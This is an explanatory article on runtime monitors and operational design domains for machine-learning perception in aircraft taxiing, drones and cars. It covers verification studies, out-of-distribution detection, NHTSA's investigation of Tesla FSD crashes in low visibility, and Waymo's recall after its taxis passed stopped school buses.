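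This condition has seven states on the coarsest grid and 301 on the finest, exactly one for each combination of offset and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. This shows that the monitor works by dead reckoning, starting from a known position and adding up the commands since then. It never uses the image, so fog and shadows can't distort its estimate of the aircraft's position. But that estimate depends entirely on the starting position and the dynamics model. If a crosswind pushes the aircraft one square to the left, the monitor still places it in the centre and allows the report that sends it off the taxiway.

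A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a model, confirmed that the monitored aircraft never breaks either requirement. The team also calculated the probability that the monitor would have to intervene, which approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. The paper's error rates for the coarsest grid imply a probability of about 8 percent by the second command and about 50 percent by the tenth. The guarantee holds within the model, but an aircraft that stops this often is of little use.

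### Measured error rates instead of the worst case

The weakest assumption allows for a network that is arbitrarily wrong. In a companion study, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and network with measured probabilities of each output. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, with these results for heading:

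| True heading | Output "left", % | Output "straight", % | Output "right", % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Straight | 30.4 | 67.5 | 2.1 |
| Right | 10.7 | 37.7 | 51.6 |

A similar table covers the offset in five ranges. Combining the two tables gives the probability of each command. When the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight ahead, the controller needlessly turns it right 27 percent of the time and left 12 percent of the time. After a needless right turn, there is a 3.7 percent chance that the next command is another right turn, which takes the heading past 35 degrees. The probability of failing this way in the first two commands is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 percent.

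A model checker does the same for every possible path. Over ten commands, the published rates give a failure probability of about 18 percent. The coarser model gives about 50 percent, since its monitor intervenes exactly when the aircraft would otherwise fail. Both models use the same heading error rates, so the difference comes mainly from the grid. One turn moves the aircraft across a third of the taxiway in the coarser model and a fifth in the other. Neither figure is a good estimate of the risk to a real aircraft, but engineers could use such a model to compare two networks.

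For one such comparison, the team found patterns in the network's internal activity that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When a pattern appears, the system discards the image and takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. On the roughly 82 percent of images that passed this check, accuracy rose from 62 to 66 percent for offset and from 70 to 76 percent for heading. When the aircraft was pointing right, the network output "left" 4.8 percent of the time instead of 10.7 percent. The modelled aircraft also failed less often.

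Ten rejections in a row would have a probability of about three in 100 million if they were independent, but successive pictures of the same tarmac are not independent, and neither were the Uber car's successive readings in Tempe. The main calculation has the same weakness, because it draws each step's error independently.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the images are representative and the error rates stay fixed. The second assumption is doubtful for this network, because *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) found that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. Error rates measured on a mixture of the two may not be accurate for either. The team also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but these don't account for a change in lighting. The calculation hit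 a two-hour limit beyond a horizon of four steps, so the team couldn't analyze long runs.

### Learning the limits from simulated failures

Another approach is to run the whole system many times and learn which conditions precede a failure. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) defines the operational design domain as a set of observation histories. A history belongs to the set if every run of the system that could have produced it stays safe for the next *d* steps. Nobody can list all such histories for a real system, so engineers train a classifier to approximate the set.

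Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, did this for a version of TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. They ran 500 simulations set between 6 am and 6 pm, a third of them in rain. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course, and had to get within 2.5 metres of the line in ten seconds and stay there. At each moment, the team recorded whether the aircraft would meet this requirement in at least eight of ten time steps, beginning five steps ahead. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict this. They weighted the training so that the tree missed fewer dangerous situations but gave more false alarms.

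The tree, given only the weather, the time of day and the starting position, raised the alarm mainly on clear afternoons. The aircraft's own shadow was causing errors in the network's output, and the aircraft left the runway in most simulations under these conditions. Alarms were much rarer on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow. In earlier work, retraining the network on afternoon images had removed the shadow problem.

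Even with the monitor running, the aircraft often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers. Long black skid marks covered the centre line there, and the tree's inputs did not include them. The team added skid marks to the inputs and trained a new tree on sequences of ten time steps. After ten steps on skid marks, the new monitor switched to a stand-in for manual control, which steered the aircraft back to the centre. The monitor then returned control to TaxiNet.

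The tree revealed a cause that the weakest assumption could not, because that method does not consider why an output is wrong. But everything the tree learned came from a simulator, including how shadows and skid marks look. The simulations also covered few of the possible conditions. Torfah and colleagues count 6,144 combinations of time, cloud, rain, starting position and skid marks, even when each is divided coarsely. Without skid marks there are 3,072, and 500 simulations can start in at most a sixth of them, so the tree has to generalise to the rest. A real aircraft would also need a reliable way to detect skid marks.

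Later work by Torfah's group searches for counterexamples, which are cases where the monitor missed a failure or raised a false alarm, and retrains the monitor with them included. Cluitmans tested a variation of this method in three simulated scenarios in which a car had to avoid a parked car and braked when the monitor raised an alarm. In simple scenarios, collisions became very rare and the share of runs with an alarm was stable. In more complex ones, the trees fitted their training data too closely and raised far too many alarms. Counting only missed alarms would not have tested the monitor adequately, because a correct alarm can still come too late for the car to stop.

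### Drawing a boundary around recorded data

If engineers have records from normal operation, they can try to derive the domain directly from those. In January 2026 a team at the German Aerospace Center proposed a way to do this. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded state, such as a combination of altitude and speed, as the centre of a small region of influence. A new state *x* has an affinity αᵢ(x) with record *i*, which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The overall affinity is

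α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

For example, a state with an affinity of 0.6 to each of two records, and almost none to the others, has an overall affinity of 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. The state is inside the domain if this value reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some records and decide what share of valid states they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they also have records of states that must be outside, the method shrinks the nearby regions of influence until it excludes them all.

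The team tested the method on two prototypes of a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. The correct domain was already known, so they could check the result on a million test states. They set the threshold to exclude 10 percent of valid states.

| Result | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states used | 622,110 | 385,925 |
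| Test states inside the known domain, % | 78.9 | 73.8 |
| Accepted states that were inside it, % | over 99 | over 99 |
| States inside it that the method accepted, % | 59.2 | 46.1 |

The method rarely accepted a state it should have rejected, but it rejected about half of the valid ones. The 10 percent limit covers only new states from the same source as the records, and the recorded flights never visited large parts of the permitted domain. Used as a monitor, the method would raise many alarms in safe but unfamiliar conditions.

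The new method did much better than the convex hull, the shape an elastic band would make around the data. When the team cut a region out of the vertical system's domain, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of test points from the gap. The new method wrongly accepted 4.2 percent, or 0.55 percent when the team gave it points from the gap as examples to exclude.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge the method's main limit, which is that the boundary shows where data are plentiful, and this may differ from where the system is safe. If the records include dangerous states that nobody has labelled as dangerous, those states fall inside the domain. For TaxiNet, a year of recordings from clear afternoons would put unsafe conditions inside the boundary. The team also hasn't tested how well the method works when later operation differs from the recorded data.

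### When the conditions on paper don't match the failures

People usually describe operating conditions in words such as "no rain" or "not after dusk". A cautious engineer might have restricted TaxiNet to dry, bright days, but that would still have allowed the clear afternoons when it failed. Rain and dusk affect how well people see, but a network may fail on a pattern that doesn't match these categories or has no everyday name.

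*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different starting point for aviation. It describes the operating domain by measurable parameters with permitted ranges, then classifies the data that the system can encounter. A group from Thales, Airbus, NASA's Ames Research Center and an engineering consultancy produced it as part of an effort by two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, to write certification guidance for aircraft that use machine learning.

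Their example is a model used during take-off, with one range for altitude and another for Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). A model's ranges can be narrower than those of the component that contains it. In the example, the component has to work from 1,300 feet below sea level, but there are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on, so the model's range begins at zero. The component then needs another way to handle the lower altitudes.

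The most troublesome inputs are what Kaakai and colleagues call novelty data, which satisfy every stated range but would be outside the domain if its description included one more parameter. In the example, the description omits air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and the model can receive a normal-looking input and give a response suited to other conditions. TaxiNet's images with skid marks also fit this definition, because the first decision tree accepted cloudy mornings whether or not there was rubber on the centre line.

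Novelty data are hard to detect in operation because a monitor would have to measure the missing parameter to recognise them. A data-driven boundary has the same limitation, since it can only use the parameters that someone chose to record. Adding a neural network to detect unfamiliar inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out because each would need its own operational design domain.

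Kaakai and colleagues recommend searching thoroughly for relevant parameters during design and checking whether the model's outputs fall in a plausible range. If a data-processing mistake turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, the input still looks ordinary, and comparing it with an independent sensor is one of the few ways to notice the error. They also want engineers to review data from service and revise the domain when it proves wrong. In their example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the stated limit of Mach 0.4 during take-off, so engineers must either exclude cargo aircraft from the design or raise the limit to Mach 0.5.

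## Tesla's low-visibility warnings: detecting that the conditions have been left

Stating the conditions under which a system works helps little if nothing detects when they end. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that a human must supervise. It relies on cameras alone, so Tesla gave it a runtime monitor that should warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating FSD's crashes in poor visibility since October 2024. NHTSA is now mainly concerned that the monitor may miss these conditions or warn drivers too late.

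### What a monitor can check

A monitor can check the operating conditions, the input to the model, or what the model does with that input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses this division to compare monitors from different research fields.

The simplest monitors compare measured quantities with the written limits of the operational design domain. A rule such as "altitude between 20 and 50 metres" involves no learning, so engineers can verify it like any other software. But the system must be able to measure every quantity. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, set numerical limits for a self-parking car, with five classes of fog. Visibility is at least 1,610 metres in the lightest and under 60 metres in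 the densest. A car with only cameras would have to estimate these distances from pictures degraded by the fog.

Other monitors look for inputs unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review dozens of methods, many of which use one of these measures:

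- *Confidence.* A classifier gives each class *i* a score *zᵢ* and converts the scores into shares, exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*). The monitor rejects an image if the largest share is too small. But the shares depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5, 1 and 1 give a confidence of 96 percent, and so do scores of 1, −3 and −3. Some detectors therefore use the sum in the denominator, which is 154 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. A small sum suggests that the training data contained few similar inputs.
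- *Distance.* The monitor measures how far an input is from the training data, allowing for properties that vary together. Suppose two image properties are *x* and *y* standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then (*x*² − 2ρ*xy* + *y*²) / (1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.8, an image that is 1.5 above average on both properties has a distance of 1.6. An image that is 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other has a distance of 4.7, although neither value is unusual by itself.
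- *Reconstruction error.* An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it. If it has learned only from ordinary images, it usually rebuilds strange ones badly, and the monitor measures the difference. This works less well for images at the edge of the training data.

Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several scores computed from a trained model. Plain confidence did best overall, but no score came first on every dataset and model. These detection methods also have the same weakness as a boundary drawn around recorded data, because a model may handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

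Monitors that check the model's response look more directly for errors. One method records the range of the network's internal values on training images that it got right, and raises an alarm when a new image produces values outside that range. Another looks for implausible outputs, such as an object that vanishes between two frames or changes its label. It would have found many such outputs before the Tempe crash. But if a network never detects the car ahead, this method has no output to check.

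### Flight tests of an ODD monitor

The German Aerospace Center tested such monitors on a six-rotor drone that stood in for an air taxi. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe a network that looked for people on the landing site, so that the aircraft could abort its landing if it found any. The tests used mannequins instead of people. The operational design domain covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical and a marked-off part of an airfield. On some of the twelve flights the team deliberately broke these limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

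The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random 587 of them by hand. Across all the labelled images, the network found 51 percent of the mannequins, and 74 percent of its detections were correct. On the images from inside the domain, it found 87 percent of the mannequins, and 96 percent of its detections were correct. The monitor's measurements came from satellite navigation, motion sensors and a terrain map, so a bad picture could not distort them.

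The size of the improvement depends on how often and how far the team chose to leave the domain. The network still missed 13 percent of the mannequins inside the domain, and a monitor that checks only the domain's limits gives no warning of those misses. Because the team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, the tests show which images it would filter out but not whether the aircraft would respond safely.

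On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone stayed within its limits on altitude, speed and angle, so only the images could reveal the fault. Their brightness, saturation and entropy (how varied the pixel values are) looked much the same as on other flights. But edges made up at most 1 percent of each taped image and at least 10 percent of each normal one, so a simple threshold would have separated the two. The test covered only one kind of blur, and the team compared the values only after the flight.

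### Three monitors on the same runway images

Dario and colleagues compared all three approaches on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of other runways. It was wrong on 20.2 percent of the test images, by a strict standard of precision in locating the runway. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the permitted approach path, another checked the same four image properties that the German team checked, and a third checked the network's internal values.

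The first three columns of figures are percentages of all images. The last is the share of each monitor's rejections in which the network was wrong.

| What the monitor checks | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Rejections that were justified, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Position and angles | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
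| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected correct results on 31 percent of the images. If images had been rejected at random, the network would have been wrong on 20 percent of them, and the share was barely higher for the images the first two monitors rejected. On the images all three accepted, the network was still wrong 18 percent of the time.

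The position monitor is designed to keep the system inside its stated domain, not to predict errors. Here the network evidently worked about as well outside that domain as inside it. The German drone flights gave a much better result, perhaps because they went so far outside the limits.

The researchers then added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness to the test images. The figures are again percentages of all images.

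| Change to the images | Network wrong | Image properties: errors missed | Image properties: correct results rejected | Internal values: errors missed | Internal values: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 | 9.0 |
| Strong brightness | 60.5 | 0 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 9.8 |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1 | 0 | 57.9 | 32.7 | 11.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

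The image monitor's results in the first three rows look excellent only because it rejected nearly every image. In heavy fog, the network was still right on 71 percent of the images, but the monitor discarded 94 percent of those. On frosted blur, which imitates looking through frosted glass, the monitor missed most of the network's errors. A monitor that detects one kind of blur may therefore miss another, which is a reason for caution about the tape test.

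Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate in rare conditions, but they conclude that their monitors reject too much for safety-critical systems. They used only synthetic images and fairly simple versions of each monitoring approach.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better monitor can produce mostly false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose visibility is degraded in 0.5 percent of a car's driving minutes, and a monitor catches 95 percent of these but raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the others. In 10,000 minutes, it catches on average 47.5 of the 50 degraded ones and raises 99.5 false alarms in the other 9,950. Of its 147 alarms, 47.5, or 32 percent, are correct.

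In general, if *r* is the share of degraded minutes, *s* the share of them that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

For 90 percent of its alarms to be right, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05 percent, or one false alarm in 31 hours of clear driving. The original monitor's alarms are right much more often in foggier places, reaching 83 percent if 5 percent of minutes are degraded. A developer who measures the share of correct alarms in one region therefore can't assume that it applies in another.

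Drivers who get two false alarms for every real one may learn to ignore them all. The developer can raise the threshold for an alarm, but then the monitor misses more real cases. The developer can also make the monitor wait for several bad frames in a row, which avoids some false alarms but delays the real ones.

### Two seconds of visibility

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with 60 metres of visibility has two seconds before it reaches a stationary object that has just come into view. Braking at 8 m/s² from that speed takes 56 metres. That leaves 4 metres, or about an eighth of a second, for the monitor to detect the problem and alert the driver and for the driver to respond, which is less time than any driver needs to react.

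If recognition, alert and reaction together take 2 seconds, the car can stop within 60 metres only if it is travelling at 19 m/s (68 km/h) or less. Cutting the delay to 1 second raises this limit to 24 m/s (86 km/h). These figures are for a dry road and a stationary obstacle. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s and the vehicle ahead at 20 m/s, the gap closes at 10 m/s, leaving 6 seconds before contact.

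A monitor that detects 95 percent of foggy minutes may still be useless if it detects them late in the minute. It has to react while the fog is thickening, or the car has to slow down before anyone is sure a warning is needed. Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels before a limit, spaced to give a human or a backup system the time it needs. That suits fog, which often builds up over some distance, but low sun can blind a camera within a few frames as the car comes over a hill, so there may be no earlier stage to warn about.

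### Nine crashes in glare, fog or dust

Tesla's driver assistance used radar and cameras until the company began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" during this change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Companies have to report certain crashes involving such systems to NHTSA, and Tesla reported this one on 27 June 2024. Tesla began developing an update to the detector the next day.

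The agency opened its investigation, PE24031, that October. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a car with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The fatal crash involved a 2021 Model Y and the others involved Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on the website CarComplaints.

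On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and planned to analyse six more incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

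Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and found that the updated detector might have affected three of them if it had been in the cars at the time. Even those three are uncertain, because Tesla was looking back at crashes that had already happened and knew of at least the fatal one when it designed the update. In March, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detector and the updated one.

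NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. Finding crashes in bad visibility is difficult for any developer, because someone must first label the visibility in each recording. A developer that searched for its own monitor's alerts instead would miss the crashes in which the monitor had failed to give one.

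The nine crashes show that the detector can miss conditions that NHTSA considers fairly common on the road. They don't show whether drivers with FSD crash more often in fog than drivers without it, or how often the detector fails, since nobody outside Tesla knows how many times it warned a driver in good time. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on, and questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records.

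### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, many with several parts. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as a condition that the car can't clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, since wipers and headlights can deal with them.

The seventh request is closest to a demand for a written list of assumptions. For every version of FSD's perception design from 2020 to 2026, NHTSA asks which conditions weaken the system, which ones it recognises but drives through, which ones make it hand control to the driver, and which ones it cannot recognise at all. Tesla can't answer the last question from the detector's own records. It would need tests in which another instrument measures the fog, or people to label the recordings afterwards.

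For conditions that lead to a handover, the agency asks for the time between these events:

1. The fog or other obstruction comes into view, and the system recognises it.
2. The system recognises the condition, and decides whether to stay engaged.
3. The system first detects the condition, and alerts the driver.
4. The system alerts the driver, and disengages.

Some of these intervals overlap, so adding them up would count some time twice. But at 30 m/s with 60 metres of visibility, everything from the first event to the end of the driver's braking would have to fit into about two seconds. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes or steers by itself at or before the handover, and how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

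Another request suggests that the detector is itself a learned model. NHTSA asks how many examples Tesla used to train and test each of two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and how many of those examples showed fog, glare or dust. It also asks for the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences. These counts would give *s* and *f* in the formula above, but only for Tesla's test data. Calculating how often an alarm is right on the road would also require knowing how common poor visibility is there.

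The agency separately asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking linked to poor visibility, and whether these changes made the system miss more real cases. Needless braking is a nuisance and can be dangerous. But on the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That case gives some reason to think a cautious detector would do less harm than one that fails to warn in fog, although a warning light is different from sudden braking.

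### Cameras alone or a second kind of sensor

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave for switching the radar off. He said that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, and that since humans drive with eyes and a brain, cameras and neural networks should be able to drive too.

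The first reason has some merit. When the camera shows an empty road and the radar detects an obstacle, the software has to decide which to rely on. An echo from a bridge can look like a stopped vehicle, and a car that brakes for every echo will often brake needlessly. The second reason is weaker in fog, because human eyes can't see through it either and careful drivers slow down. The comparison with human drivers therefore suggests that cameras can be enough at a suitable speed, provided that the car can detect when to slow down.

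Tesla also says it has improved the cameras' performance. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Broadly, the network uses the sensor's raw measurements of light instead of a finished picture, which has lost detail in very bright and very dark areas. This could help a great deal with low sun, as long as the sensor itself is not saturated. It is less likely to solve fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars and software versions that have the feature.

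Radar could help because its waves pass through fog and dust much better than visible light does, and because it directly measures the distance and closing speed of a vehicle ahead. In some of the crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar would not necessarily have prevented the fatal crash, because pedestrians give weaker echoes than cars. Jalopnik makes a similar case for lidar, but fog and dust scatter laser light too.

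Tesla may have studied this trade-off itself. It gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has asked for all the emails, tests and data behind it, since it seems relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. Without the contents, the title is weak evidence. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one by the website Electrek, says that Musk conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar combined with vision would be better than vision alone, but maintained at the time that no satisfactory radar was available.

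A second sensor could also improve the warnings. Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates as the one in the example above, but uses radar and errs independently of the first. If the car warns the driver only when both monitors raise an alarm, it catches 90 percent of the degraded minutes instead of 95, but 98 percent of its warnings are correct instead of 32. If one false alarm in ten is common to both monitors, 82 percent of the warnings are correct, so the benefit depends on how independent the two sensors are. A detector that uses only cameras has to assess the images using those same images.

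### The driver as the fallback

Tesla's other safeguard is the driver. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. A driver who is watching the road can see fog without a warning from the car, and can slow down or take over at any time. On this view, the alert is only a convenience, and the driver is responsible for the crash even if the alert came late.

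But a driver who sees the fog may not know how well the cameras are working in it. In the German flight tests, the operator's screen showed the camera image, the network's detections and the monitor's output together, so the operator could compare them. A Tesla driver looks through a windscreen, perhaps wearing sunglasses, and may tolerate glare that is too much for the cameras. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to prevent a collision. Relying on the driver to step in therefore assumes at least that the driver is attentive and knows when help is needed.

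NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla posted that it can drive in a whiteout. When asked whether a driver could text while using a recent version, Musk said yes, depending on the surrounding traffic. A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over when visibility worsens.

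In 2024 Tesla made the "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. This may have been a sensible response to false alarms, but drivers who are looking away need the alert most and can easily miss a silent message. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the reasons for the change and any tests of it, whether drivers can dismiss such alerts, and whether Tesla has measured how quickly people respond to them.

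In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of users. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla reports 25 times better performance on critical interventions and improved handling of speed in bad weather. Lower speeds in fog would give both the software and the driver more time to react. Tesla also says it now monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving profiles. Research after the Tempe crash suggested that people become less attentive as a system fails less often. If so, this change removes some of the protection against the remaining failures.

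### The investigation in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the engineering analysis appears to be still open, and NHTSA has not announced a recall over the visibility warnings. Jalopnik notes that this stage is often the last before a recall. In its most recent decision about Tesla, on 4 December, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall 2.2 million cars for sudden acceleration, which it attributed mainly to driver error, as Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* reports.

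Tesla had to answer the July letter by 12 August or risk fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. It is unclear whether Tesla met the deadline, and its answers may never become public. In a separate inquiry this autumn, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its response confidential, except for a 30-page guide for emergency services, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*.

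That inquiry concerns the Cybercab, a driverless taxi that Tesla put into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes a car without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and the agency is examining how Tesla certified that it meets federal standards. The guide for emergency services lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the car's operating conditions, on highways as well as city streets. If the fog gets worse, no passenger can take over, so the car itself has to recognise that the fog is no longer moderate and find a safe place to stop. A remote worker may be able to advise it, but stopping on a foggy highway would still expose it to the traffic behind.

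## Waymo and school buses: an update that changed what another part relied on

A driverless taxi's software components have to work together without a driver to correct their mistakes. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. The taxis often stopped or slowed down, but then drove on too early. Waymo traced this to an update of the software that predicts what other road users intend to do.

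### How the fault arose

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a notice it filed on 10 December 2025 for 3,067 cars. The fault developed in four steps:

1. *An existing rule.* Waymo's software already had features that kept a car from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this behaviour before.
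2. *A new prediction method.* On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that predicted other road users' intentions differently. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September.
3. *A changed input.* A car would stop or slow down for a school bus. From the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. *The old rule applied.* The car drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

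Waymo had good reasons for a rule of this kind, because a taxi that never makes way can block a bus full of people. Traffic rules also conflict. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a case where a car must either cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic behind a parked delivery truck. Waymo's cars now cross the line in that case. Engineers have to rank such rules, and a bad ranking can cause harm only when both rules apply at once.

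Waymo does not explain what was wrong with the new predictions, and possibly nothing was. The driver of a school bus with its arm out does intend to drive on as soon as the children are clear, and a better prediction method might detect that intention more often. The mistake would then lie in inferring from that intention that the Waymo car is stopping the bus.

### Why testing each part alone misses it

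Engineers can test a prediction component by comparing its outputs with what road users did next in recorded traffic. Suppose stopped school buses make up 0.1 percent of the test cases. The old version wrongly reports that the car is blocking the bus in 0.01 percent of the school bus cases, and the new version does so in 2 percent. This adds only 0.002 percentage points to the total error. If the update also reduces the error on the other cases from 5 to 4 percent, the test shows a clear improvement.

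The planner would also pass its own test. Engineers might give it the true intentions of other vehicles or the outputs of the old prediction component. Either way, it would hardly ever receive a false report of a blocked school bus, so the rule about priority vehicles would look harmless.

A test of both components together could reveal the fault, but only if it included enough school buses. If false reports occurred at 2 percent of stops, engineers would need about 150 stops for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Waymo presumably tested the complete release before deploying it, but the recall notice does not describe those tests.

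A written assumption between the two components might have read, "When the prediction component outputs that this car is blocking a priority vehicle, that vehicle can go as soon as the car moves." An engineer changing the prediction method could have checked this against recordings of school buses with their stop arms extended. The analysis of TaxiNet produced similar rules by working out which outputs are dangerous in which situations.

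Even this assumption would not have been enough. Suppose a Waymo car has stopped for a school bus and a city bus is waiting behind the car. The car is blocking the city bus, so a perfectly accurate prediction would still make the car drive on. The planner also needs a rule that waiting for the school bus takes priority.

Waymo's remedy was a rule of this kind. The updated software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This is a better repair than correcting the predictions alone, because it should work even if a later update changes them again. But it still depends on the car recognising the school bus and its signals.

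### Eight weeks from the first event to the fix

The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped bus, paused, and drove around the front of it while students were getting off. It is unclear whether this was the same event. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta case (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

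In October, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October a safety committee approved a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. The hotfix reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all from 25 September to 14 November, and to no collisions.

Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout, which is short for a car recall. But according to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so it covered around 16 million miles in that time.

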